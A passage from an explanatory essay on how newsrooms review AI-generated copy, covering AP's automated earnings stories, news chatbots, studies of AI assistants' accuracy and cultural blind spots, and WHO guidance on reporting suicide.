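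Raghu designed the format mainly so that journalism keeps its attribution when outside AI systems reuse it. She told the Reuters Institute that how a newsroom stores its data is a kind of governance. She and the IPTC, the news industry's standards body, are exploring whether the format could become a standard. The format is still at an early stage, and Raghu (2025) calls it a design exercise. A language model does the labelling, with human review "as required". If nobody reviews the labels, a wrong one could cause errors in every tool that relies on it.

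### What early decisions leave to the last reader

Supporters of the final check can reply that all of this supplements the check rather than replacing it. The critics mostly agree. Simon calls human review "necessary and laudable" and compares such measures to airbags, which can avert the worst but are little use on their own in a car with failing brakes. Kasper Lindskow, who led the Danish project, told the Reuters Institute that drafts from Magna, his group's AI writing tool, aren't ready to publish and aren't meant to be. He says the main difficulty is getting the tone and angle right, which an editor can judge only by reading the draft.

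The model tests also support this reply in part. An instruction to preserve meaning is given before the text is generated, and even with a carefully written one, the output left out about a fifth of the essential information. Someone had to check the output to discover this. Yu and colleagues themselves recommend that newsrooms trace each version back to a reviewed original and check it for essential information. At the parade paper, the reporter could list the three facts that every version must contain, and whoever approves the alert or the Polish translation could compare it with the list. That is a stronger check than a general read-through, and it probably takes less time.

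Such a list would not help with an objection that the search tool never found. To catch one, somebody has to know what the tool can't read and send a reporter to look there. The argument that the check comes too late is therefore strongest when AI is used for research, and weaker when it is used to summarize or translate a story that a person has already approved.

The practical disagreement is over whether to spend limited working hours testing tools or reading copy. A fault in a tool can affect every story that passes through it, so an hour of testing will often prevent more errors than an hour of reading. But rules written in advance can only cover dangers that somebody anticipated. The Danish publisher could foresee that violent crime stories needed a limit, but nobody would have written a rule about one baker's shop on the new parade route.

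## The view that human review should be kept for what is risky

A newsroom short of reviewing hours can also publish some copy without human review. The benefit of checking an item is roughly p × c × h, where p is the chance that it contains an error, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and h is the harm the error would do. At the parade paper, a weather summary made from the forecaster's figures usually has a low p and a low h. Reading twenty weather and sports items at three minutes each would take the night editor an hour. People who hold the third view would publish those items unread so that she could spend the hour on the parade story.

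### Company earnings at the Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has taken a similar approach since 2014. Its journalists used to write about 300 company earnings reports each quarter. Poynter (2014), an American journalism institute, reported AP's announcement that software from the firm Automated Insights would produce up to 4,400.

The software works differently from a language model. *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015) quotes a Nieman Reports account of the process. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research take numbers from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases and build a data feed to AP's specifications. A program called Wordsmith then assembles each story using rules that AP editors helped set. So people exercise a good deal of judgment, but they do it before any story exists.

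AP also had people check every automated story when the first ones appeared in July 2014, and managing editor Lou Ferrara told Poynter that "the tap isn't fully open yet". According to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, journalists compared the test reports with the companies' press releases and looked for everything from spelling mistakes to wrong calculations. Stories started going straight to the wire in October 2014. Ferrara said this freed a fifth of staff time.

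There seems to be no independent count of errors in AP's automated stories. Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw their rollout, said in an interview carried by Talking Biz News that testing had exposed "a fair number of errors" but that mistakes had since become rare. Poynter (2015) made clear that the claim that the automated stories contained "far fewer errors" than human ones comes from an Automated Insights press release. By 2015 AP was publishing more than 3,000 automated stories a quarter, so even an error in one story per thousand would mean about twelve wrong stories a year.

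In one well-known case, AP reported in July 2015 that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since January. Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out that they had in fact doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, so one new share was worth about 29% of an old share's January price, and seven were worth about 203%. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* suggested that the data feed may have held figures from before the split, though Ferrara said he didn't yet know the cause. A reporter who followed the company would probably have questioned the 71% figure.

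Other faults are harder to classify as errors. Roush (2018), in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, relays complaints that some automated stories give correct figures but too little context to explain them, especially after a merger. A later automated AP story on Netflix reports a profit of $2.11 a share, below the forecast of $2.20, but doesn't explain the shortfall.

Ferrara's defence, Poynter reported, was that three paragraphs about a company are better than none, particularly if a local paper follows them up. That is a good argument for a small manufacturer whose results nobody else would cover, but a weak one for Netflix, which reporters write about anyway. If few people read the manufacturer's story, an error in it may also go unnoticed for longer.

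AP's experience therefore supports publishing without review only when the data are structured, the rules are fixed and months of output have already been checked. It provides little evidence about language models, because Wordsmith could get a number wrong but, unlike a language model, could not invent a quotation from the chief executive. A newsroom that switched to a language model would need to measure p again.

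### Chatbot answers

Chatbot answers go out without human review because checking them all is impractical. ChatEurope (2026), a news project led by Agence France-Presse and funded by the European Union, runs a chatbot that answers questions from a database of its partners' articles. It received about 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly 184 a day. At two minutes each, checking the answers would take about six hours a day, and the reviewers would need to read all 24 official EU languages. Readers would also have to wait until a reviewer was free. Personalised versions of a story raise the same problem.

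Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* commits newsrooms that adopt it to "strive to verify" any generative AI material readers see, with an explicit exception for content published without prior review, such as chatbot responses. For that content, the newsroom promises clear safeguards, verified material and regular monitoring by editors. It also promises to test such tools for fairness and accuracy and to build them so that someone can turn them off. The template doesn't define "clear" or "regular", so each newsroom has to decide how many answers its editors read and how often.

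ChatEurope shows what such safeguards can involve. Its team first used the fastest model available, but switched to a slower, better one after finding that the answers lacked details from the articles. That change improved every later answer, which correcting answers one by one could not have done. The team still finds errors in translations, particularly in the names of people and places, and doesn't claim that the chatbot is free of mistakes. It also misses some problems because it can't tell when a user leaves dissatisfied.

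Each answer also links to its sources so readers can check it, but many probably don't. Only 4% of people in 27 markets say they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. The 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, so the rate among users must be higher.

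The exception for chatbots conflicts with the rest of this view because it is based on format, not risk. A weather summary can go out unread because it is low risk, but a chatbot's answers go out unread whatever their subject. Chat Migrante, a chatbot for Spanish speakers in the United States from the fact-checking organisation Factchequeado, presumably gets questions from migrants for whom a wrong answer could be harmful. Factchequeado limits it to chosen official sources and its own journalism. The Reuters Institute reports that Factchequeado also negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier and runs its own evaluation every two weeks. Those are serious precautions, but a rule that reserved human review for risky material would give Chat Migrante's answers high priority.

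### How AI assistants answered news questions

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer news questions when no editor reviews the answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

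| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raises the headline figure of 45%, which would be about 34% without Gemini. Accuracy is probably the better guide to harm. Overall, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the assistants differed little, ranging from 18% to 22%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations. For instance, Perplexity attributed a statement about a refuse workers' strike to Birmingham City Council, but the evaluators couldn't find the statement anywhere.

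The study had no human-written answers for comparison, and the broadcasters had an interest in the result because they were asking regulators to act against AI companies. The models are also old. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

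No later international round of the EBU's research seems to have appeared. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research in October 2025, according to its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), and was still citing the same figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish readership research company repeated the exercise with 60 questions to each of three assistants and found significant errors in 46% of answers (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026).

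These error rates are for general assistants that search the open web, so they don't apply to a chatbot that uses only its newsroom's own articles. This restriction removes some causes of error, such as outdated pages from other sites, but not all of them. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with lines from a Radio France comedy segment and presented them as fact. A database of everything Radio France had broadcast would have contained that segment too.

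### Faults that appear only across many texts

People who favour selective review can answer that reading every item can also miss problems. James Fletcher of the BBC says that a skew towards male pronouns in translation is visible across 10,000 texts but not in one. For example, Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a tool that translates a report about an unnamed doctor into English has to choose between them. Suppose it uses "he" 60% of the time. A reviewer who reads 20 such translations will see about twelve with "he", but a tool that used both pronouns equally often would produce twelve or more in a quarter of such batches, so she has no reason to suspect a skew. In 10,000 translations, the tool will use "he" about 6,000 times, while a tool that used both equally often would almost always use it between 4,850 and 5,150 times.

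Each of the 6,000 translations may be defensible by itself, so even a perfect reviewer of single items would approve them all. To find the skew, someone has to think of checking pronouns and then count them across many translations. If she counts only published texts, the skew has already reached readers, so a newsroom would do better to run a large batch of old stories through the tool before launch. Neither Fletcher nor Kasper Lindskow of JP/Politikens proposes such counts as a replacement for reading single items.

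A related weakness is that reviewers who all live in the same city and mix with the same people will tend to miss the same things, so a second reader will catch less of what the first missed. In David Caswell's example of the BBC and the EU referendum, more checks by the same newsroom would hardly have revealed the anger it had missed. Caswell's account is one man's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible, and it weakens the assumption that c is high whenever a person does the checking.

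Counting can help with this too. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet experimented with measuring who appears in its coverage, and its figures also showed that women read little of its political reporting. Martin Schori, who then led its editorial AI work, told the Reuters Institute that this could mean women don't like politics, but he thought it more likely that the paper covered politics in a way that didn't attract them. The figures fit both explanations, so an editor still had to interpret them, and an editor with the old blind spot might have chosen the first.

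### Routine items that turn out to be risky

Selective review requires editors to sort items before anyone has read them. They will sort by topic or format, and neither predicts errors very well. In the EBU and BBC study, only 9% of AI assistants' answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, not counting sourcing problems. The figure was 47% for answers about how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed, almost the same as for answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The World Cup and earthquake questions both have a number as the answer, so an editor might well have classed both as safe. But the death toll had kept changing, and the assistants mixed reports from different days.

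The Polish results raise doubts about using a subject's seriousness to decide what needs human review. Answers on topics from national newspapers had a significant error 33% of the time, compared with 67% for topics from luxury women's magazines, which included advice. There were few questions on each topic, so the exact percentages mean little, but they don't support the idea that soft subjects are safe.

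In its pilot of AI-generated stories, Business Insider ran obituaries of chief executives under the same byline as stories about lottery jackpots. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller told TheWrap, in *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, that further reporting wouldn't necessarily "add a ton of value" to these stories. That criterion covers what a reporter could add but leaves out the harm an error could do. A wrong jackpot might annoy a few ticket holders, while a wrong cause of death could hurt a family. Human editors oversee both kinds of story at Business Insider, but a newsroom that used Heller's criterion to decide which stories could skip review would exempt the obituaries too.

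The parade paper could make the same mistake with traffic news. Suppose that software turns the council's road closures into short notices and publishes them automatically. One Friday a notice gives the street, the date and the hours of a closure, all correctly. It has just told everyone who wants a fight where the parade will be and when. The paper could have the software hold any notice that mentions a parade, but only if someone had thought of it and the council's data used that word. (Some newsrooms sort their stories into formal risk tiers, which a later section describes.)

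Another flaw of sorting by cost is that the copy no editor has read may go mostly to readers with the least choice. ChatEurope answers in 24 languages, but its partners supply articles in only seven, so readers in at least 17 languages get only machine-generated versions of articles written in another language. The American newspaper audit similarly found far more AI text in articles in languages other than English. The EBU and BBC found serious faults in all the languages they tested, so small languages may not get worse output, but they have fewer editors who could notice a bad answer.

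Ferrara would reply that some news in Maltese or Latvian is better than none, and for football results he is probably right. A publisher could also pay a speaker of the language to read a random sample. If she reads 50 answers and finds no serious errors, the publisher can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to read 300 answers without finding a serious error.

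## What language models miss about cultural context

How much a newsroom needs such a reader depends on what the software gets wrong. "Cultural nuance" is too vague to test, but researchers can test its parts, and a mistake in any of them could cause trouble in the parade story.

| Part of cultural context | How it could go wrong in the parade story |
|---|---|
| Loaded words | A summary changes the organisers' "parade" to "march", a word only their opponents use |
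| Idiom and satire | A councillor's sarcastic "what a peaceful day that will be" becomes a prediction |
| Forms of respect | One community's cleric gets his title, while the other's appears by surname only |
| Who may speak for whom | A councillor from across town becomes the voice of "residents" |
| Tone | A cheerful alert about "a day of colour" goes out on the anniversary of a death |
| Local history | A caption calls the new street "quiet", though a man died there after a parade in 1994 |

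Checking the text against the council's documents would not catch most of these slips, just as it would not catch the switch from "opened" to "could open". Models make these slips for several reasons, some easier to fix than others.

### Uneven training data

A model learns from text, so it tends to do best on subjects that people write about often, in languages with plenty of writing online. About 30 million people speak Igbo, a language of southern Nigeria, but they pass on much of their culture orally. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 questions about proverbs, kinship, food, festivals, funerals and etiquette. The team drew the questions from community sources and checked them with native speakers. One question was about the practical lesson in the proverb that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can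 reach.

With four options to choose from, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was right 99.0% of the time in English but only 46.1% in Igbo. AfriqueQwen, a model built for African languages, fell from 99.5% to 74.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 1.1 points. Most of these models are now old, so their scores matter less than how they did without the options, when they had to explain their answers in a few sentences. A model can often rule out three bad options without being able to explain the right one. Native speakers marked 1,415 answers and found serious gaps in most models' cultural knowledge, even in English.

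The team also had models mark the written answers. The models' marks agreed with the human marks on language quality but not on whether the content was true to the culture. A newsroom that used one model to check another's cultural accuracy could run into the same problem.

Older tests need care for similar reasons. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about 45 regions. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes its two formats, multiple choice and a harder true-or-false version. The best early score on the harder version was 61.5%, according to *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a paper about a Danish culture test. Another benchmark, BLEnD, includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in northern Nigeria. Uzor and colleagues point out that people there don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

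Training data can also be thin for ordinary behaviour, because people rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating, then compared the spread of the estimates with the spread in the survey:

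compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages

A value of 1 would mean the model got the size of the differences right. The four models averaged 0.43 to 0.49, so they made societies look less than half as different as they are. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Their estimates correlated with survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because people write more openly about behaviour they find vulgar, but 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

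None of the four models reproduced the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. The survey didn't use representative samples, and about 70% of respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy, so the high share of students probably isn't the main reason for the mismatch. The researchers can't say whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Either way, an editor who asks a model how readers abroad will react to a sentence should be wary of the answer.

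### The default audience

A language model's output implies a certain audience. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. The ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, where the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness. The default reader therefore matches the models' estimates of Americans better than it matches actual Americans.

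*InsideOut* (2025) describes a test in which five models from 2024 wrote interview scripts set in different cultures. Scripts set in the United States overwhelmingly took an insider's point of view, while those set in less well-represented cultures were much more likely to take an outsider's. A script written from an outsider's point of view for the parade paper might explain the marchers' customs as something "they" do, even though many of the paper's readers will be marching.

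Small words can have this effect too, since "this community" makes the writer sound closer to the community than "that community" does. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) compares how people and models choose such words in English and Chinese. The models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed significantly from human speakers on most items in both languages. The test did not involve news writing, and a statistically significant difference can be too small for a reader to notice.

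Models may also miss differences in what readers of different languages take from a story. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories in different languages. Nearly all the models produced morals that were more alike across languages than the human ones. Readers of the English and Polish versions of the parade story might see different points in it, but a model summarising both versions would probably give them the same point.

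### Details that nobody points out

A language model may know a cultural norm but fail to apply it while doing something else. Older tests such as NormAd ask a model directly whether an action is socially acceptable. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead hides a culturally sensitive detail inside an ordinary request. In one example from Türkiye, where throwing away bread is disrespectful, the user plans to discard some as a minor part of a larger task. For each of ten countries, two native speakers selected 100 such requests in the country's main language. The topics include grief, forms of address, gifts and local law.

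A model scored a point if it mentioned the problem. These are the results for six of the ten leading models.

| Model | United States | India | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 63% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 58% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 63% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84% | 41% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56% | 14% | 25.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 4% | 11.5% |
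| Average of ten models | 69.5% | 37.7% | 49.9% |

When the sensitive detail was the main subject of a short question, the ten models recognised it 83.2% of the time on average. In the longer requests, the average fell to 49.9%, and every model did worse. Much of the failure therefore comes from missing the detail in a longer request, rather than from lacking the information needed to recognise it. Most newsroom tasks resemble the longer requests. When an editor asks a model to cut the parade story to 80 words, the request is about length, and the loaded word is only a small part of the text.

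The scoring may be slightly harsh, because a model that avoided the problem without mentioning it got no credit. The Igbo results are a reason to be wary of using GPT-5.2 as the marker, but it only had to decide whether an answer mentioned a known problem, and it agreed with human markers 87.6% of the time. Most of the models built for a particular country scored below 15%. Choi and colleagues didn't give the requests to people, so we don't know how many of the details a busy sub-editor would have noticed.

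### Translating the news

Translation tests show a similar gap. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on novels and found that they often recognised a culture-specific item but still failed to translate it properly. Novels are harder to translate than most news copy, though, and a newspaper can add a brief explanation where a novel's translator may not want to.

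The test closest to newsroom work is small. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) used GPT-5.2 to translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese. They compared a plain instruction with three more detailed ones. The most detailed was a brief giving the translator's role, the audience, the purpose and the place of publication. They wrote each instruction in three languages, which produced 12 translations per instruction type and 48 in all. Two people with professional Spanish–Chinese translation experience marked the errors and resolved their disagreements together.

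| Type of error | Plain instruction | Full brief |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward phrasing | 38 | 19 |
| Unidiomatic phrasing | 38 | 40 |
| Punctuation and grammar | 19 | 16 |
| Mistranslation | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 95 | 78 |

The brief halved awkward phrasing, which reads badly in any context. It did not reduce unidiomatic phrasing, which is understandable but not how a Chinese editorial would put it. Only nine of the 346 errors were mistranslations. That is encouraging, but El País editorials are polished prose in a major language, and an interview with an angry resident speaking in dialect would be a harder test. The evaluators had no human translation to score the same way, so the error counts don't show whether a professional would have done better.

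Automatic scoring ranked the full brief last because it measures similarity to a single reference translation. A newsroom that used these scores to choose its translation prompt would have picked the plain instruction, which the two translators liked least.

An article can lose cultural context before a model starts its main task. In *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a study of how well models can rate European news by editorial values, researchers first translated all 30 articles into English. They warn that this can remove linguistic, cultural and political nuance, though they didn't measure the loss. The same approach would be convenient for any newsroom that works in several languages and wants a single tool.

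### What happened in a student newsroom

A model also lacks information about who is publishing or what happened this morning unless somebody supplies it. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences in a small newsroom that the researchers ran at an American university for 14 weeks. Five student journalists turned local news articles into short TikTok videos, and a faculty member edited them. The students had a tool called ReelFramer, which ran on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. ReelFramer suggests characters based on an article and drafts a script as an explanatory dialogue, a re-enactment or a comic analogy. The journalist then edits the script and plays the roles on camera.

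The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool, and published 16. In three cases the tool's proposals were socially inappropriate. The first involved an article about new services from doulas, who support women through pregnancy and birth. The article quoted women of colour, who face higher risks in pregnancy, and the tool suggested that the students play pregnant Black women. They didn't think they could do so respectfully, so they changed the characters to worried relatives.

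The second story was about how emergency alert tests can endanger victims of domestic violence by revealing hidden phones. The tool produced a playful script. The student wrote her own, in which a women's shelter explains the danger to the American communications regulator, and her video got by far the most views in the study.

The third article reported what Black History Month meant to members of a women's basketball club. The team dropped the video because none of the journalists was both Black and a woman, and new characters would have drawn attention away from the people the article was meant to focus on. Sorrentino and colleagues treat deciding whose knowledge is legitimate as part of a newsroom's editorial authority, which this team used when it chose not to publish the video.

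The people who would have had to perform the scripts recognised these problems. The editor found different faults in review, which the makers had accepted and filmed. Wang and colleagues called a fault major if the whole video needed reshooting and minor if only part of it did. They also ran a four-week version with two professional television journalists.

| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
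| Videos made | 26 | 6 |
| Major faults that came from the tool | 11 of 15 | 4 of 6 |
| Minor faults that came from the tool | 15 of 19 | 5 of 8 |

For the students, that is 26 of 34 faults, or 76%. But they had used the tool for 77% of the videos, so the count doesn't show that it produced more faults than students working alone. The makers let these faults through even though they had to speak the lines aloud. One student script attributed information to "a little bird". A professional filmed a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

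Most of the faults were about craft, such as scripts that were too long or had too few facts. The main exception was tone. The most common major fault was an overly positive script, either too quirky for subjects such as homelessness or so cheerful about a town's award that it sounded like an advertisement. The editor also noticed that a professional's video about a scam relied on the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation that many young TikTok viewers don't know.

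Wang and colleagues assembled the newsroom for the study. The editor, who was one of the researchers, judged both what counted as a fault and where it came from. The team asked 42 students whether the videos were informative and entertaining, but apparently didn't ask the communities in the stories whether anything was offensive. There could have been a fourth inappropriate proposal that nobody recognised.

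### What better models and more context have fixed

Nobody seems to have repeated the ReelFramer study with a current model. A newer one would probably write fewer phrases like "training my own railings", but it would still need to be told who was going to play the characters. The playful tone also came partly from the tool, which was designed to make news entertaining. Wang and colleagues attribute the most important failures to a video format that didn't suit the story, and a better model may follow an unsuitable instruction even more faithfully.

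More context does help with some things, as with the brief for the El País editorials. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) reports that supplying cultural background improved models' reasoning, most for the Qwen family and least for Llama. The test includes false comparisons such as "so this is just like our custom", which journalists also make when they explain a distant festival to readers at home.

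How well a model reads cultural context can also depend on the language of the prompt. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't literally mean what they say. An Iranian taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time" expects the passenger to insist on paying. If a model summarising an interview took that offer literally, it could wrongly report that drivers were giving free rides. With prompts in English, the models responded appropriately in 34–42% of the situations that called for taarof. With prompts in Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o rose by 33.1 percentage points.

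A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of one Llama model's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Further training on 532 examples brought the model much closer to those expectations, so a newsroom with enough good examples might be able to teach a tool some forms of respect.

Prompting a model in the local language doesn't reliably help. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a gain of 8.8 points for questions about Chinese culture, but Igbo prompts made most models' answers worse. In Eriksson's study, local languages brought only a modest improvement. Choi's team found that English prompts made models better at noticing problems in the non-European languages but worse at noticing them in the European ones. A newsroom would have to test its own tool in the languages it uses.

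Models' failure to notice incidental details is harder to fix with context, because someone has to know which context to supply. An editor could ask a model about each sensitive point separately, which should bring it closer to the 83.2% than the 49.9%, but she would have to recognise those points first. She also can't tell the model what nobody at the desk knows, which may include the reason not to name the baker's shop.

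### Whether an editor from outside does better

Many editors who approve copy about a culture don't belong to it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 of their scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language.

| Who answered | Taarof appropriate | Taarof inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
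| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompts in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The groups are small, but non-Iranians scored barely higher than the models in situations that called for taarof. DeepSeek's 68.6% with Persian prompts was higher than the heritage speakers' score, although the human participants answered under the standard English conditions. An outside editor has little to add to a 2024 model on this kind of knowledge, and perhaps less to a current one. A model can even predict the average opinion better than insiders, as in a US study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, where models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most of the human participants.

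An outsider can be useful without knowing the answer, though. The students in the ReelFramer study weren't Black women, but they saw that they shouldn't play Black women in a video. Seeing this required knowing who the students were and how the video would look, and the tool had no information about either. An editor who suspects that a phrase means more than it seems to can also call someone who would know. That works only if something in the text makes her suspicious, and a fluent translation may not.

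Insiders also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Native speakers missed almost a fifth of the taarof situations. Uzor's team removed or changed any Igbo question on which the speakers couldn't agree, and treated the states of Imo and Ebonyi separately because people within one language group differ. At the newspaper covering the parade, a reviewer from the marchers' community may see nothing wrong with a headline that people on the new street find threatening. The newspaper would need a reader from each community, and an editor to decide when they disagree.

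## Whether machines or editors can foresee the effects of a story

Readers from both communities may agree on what the parade headline means, but the editor still has to guess what they will do after reading it, and she rarely finds out whether she was right. Suicide coverage is a partial exception because governments register deaths. Since the 1970s, researchers have used these records to compare suicide numbers before and after a news report.

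### Imitation after news of a suicide

Researchers call a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which was followed by a reported spike in suicides among young men. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 review by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues in the medical journal BMJ, covers 31 usable studies and bases its main results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias. It gives these results as rate ratios. A ratio of 1.13 means that the suicide rate after the coverage was 13% higher than before it, or than earlier trends would predict.

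| Coverage | What the studies counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08–1.18) |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) |
| Any reporting on suicide | All suicides, for each extra article | 5 | 1.002 (0.997–1.008) |

The 13% is an average of very different cases. The rise was about 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowers the average to 10%. Some studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished, which would make the true average lower still.

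None of this proves that coverage causes deaths, since nobody can choose at random which countries hear the news. But the 30% rise in deaths by the same method is hard to explain without imitation. A recession might raise suicides in general, but it wouldn't disproportionately raise suicides by the method newspapers had just described.

The result for general reporting does not prove that ordinary stories are safe. Those five studies counted articles of every kind, including ones about prevention, and mostly looked at deaths on the following day. None separated careful reports from lurid ones, so the effects of harmful and helpful stories may have cancelled out.

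The World Health Organization's guide for journalists, *Preventing suicide* (2023), is less cautious than the review and treats the extra deaths as ones that would not have happened without the coverage. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler was a lead author of both, but in the review he and his colleagues write that they couldn't test causality.

Evidence on helpful stories is stronger in one respect, because researchers have run randomised trials. WHO reports that stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis slightly reduce suicidal thoughts in vulnerable audiences. Deaths are too rare to measure in trials of that size. WHO's guide also cites an American hip hop song whose title was a crisis line's phone number. In the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the line received about 6.9% more calls than expected and there were 5.5% fewer suicides.

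### What the WHO guidelines ask

WHO asks journalists to leave out the method, the place and the contents of any note, and not to reduce the death to a single cause. The headline shouldn't mention the method or the place, and normally shouldn't contain the word "suicide" either. The story shouldn't lead the page or the bulletin. It should tell readers where to get help, preferably at the top, and list only a few services, with contact details that somebody has checked. (The International Association for Suicide Prevention publishes lists of crisis services.)

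Much of this advice on covering suicide concerns headlines and news alerts, which a newsroom may now get from a separate AI tool. WHO suggests that the reporter work with whoever writes the headline, and says news alerts should not state the method. It also warns that writing headlines for search engines can conflict with safe wording. Someone who sets up a headline tool to attract search traffic has therefore already made a decision about the headlines of suicide stories, probably without thinking of them.

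Suicide-reporting guidelines seem to change what newspapers print. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of items that followed the advice on leaving out the method rose by about a third, and the share that gave accurate facts about suicide and its prevention rose by more than half. It is much less clear whether fewer people died, because only three of the studies counted suicides. The best-known success is in Vienna, where suicides on the subway fell by 75% after newspapers toned down their reports, but that was only one city, and other things may have contributed.

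### A suicide story at the final check

Suppose the parade paper receives a police statement about the death of a 16-year-old pupil. A drafting tool turns it into a 200-word story, a headline and an alert. The headline includes the word "suicide" and the school's name. The second paragraph describes the method, the third links the death to exam results, and the story doesn't list a helpline.

| What a model can test in the text | What the editor has to find out |
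|---|---|
| Does the headline contain the word "suicide"? | Has another pupil died recently? |
| Does the story describe the method or the place? | Do people already associate the place with such deaths? |
| Does it give a single cause? | Who mentioned the exams, and do the parents agree? |
| Does it include a helpline? | Will anyone answer tonight, in a language the pupils speak? |
| Could readers identify the pupil? | Have the parents told the younger brother, who goes to the same school? |

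An editor could correct everything in the left-hand column in a few minutes, with or without a model, and still have a story that might be a mistake to publish. If the head teacher tells her that another pupil died five weeks ago, she has to consider whether to run the story at all. WHO cites an American study of youth suicide clusters, which found that prominent, detailed newspaper stories had often followed the first death. WHO's guide also warns against flooding a community with coverage, even coverage about prevention, so a feature on coping with exam stress, which she might have planned as the responsible follow-up, could be too much.

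Software could search the paper's archive for earlier deaths at the school, but a paper that follows the WHO advice will have reported few of them, and those briefly and without naming the school. The editor therefore has to phone the school or the local health service to ask about them.

### How well models apply the guidelines

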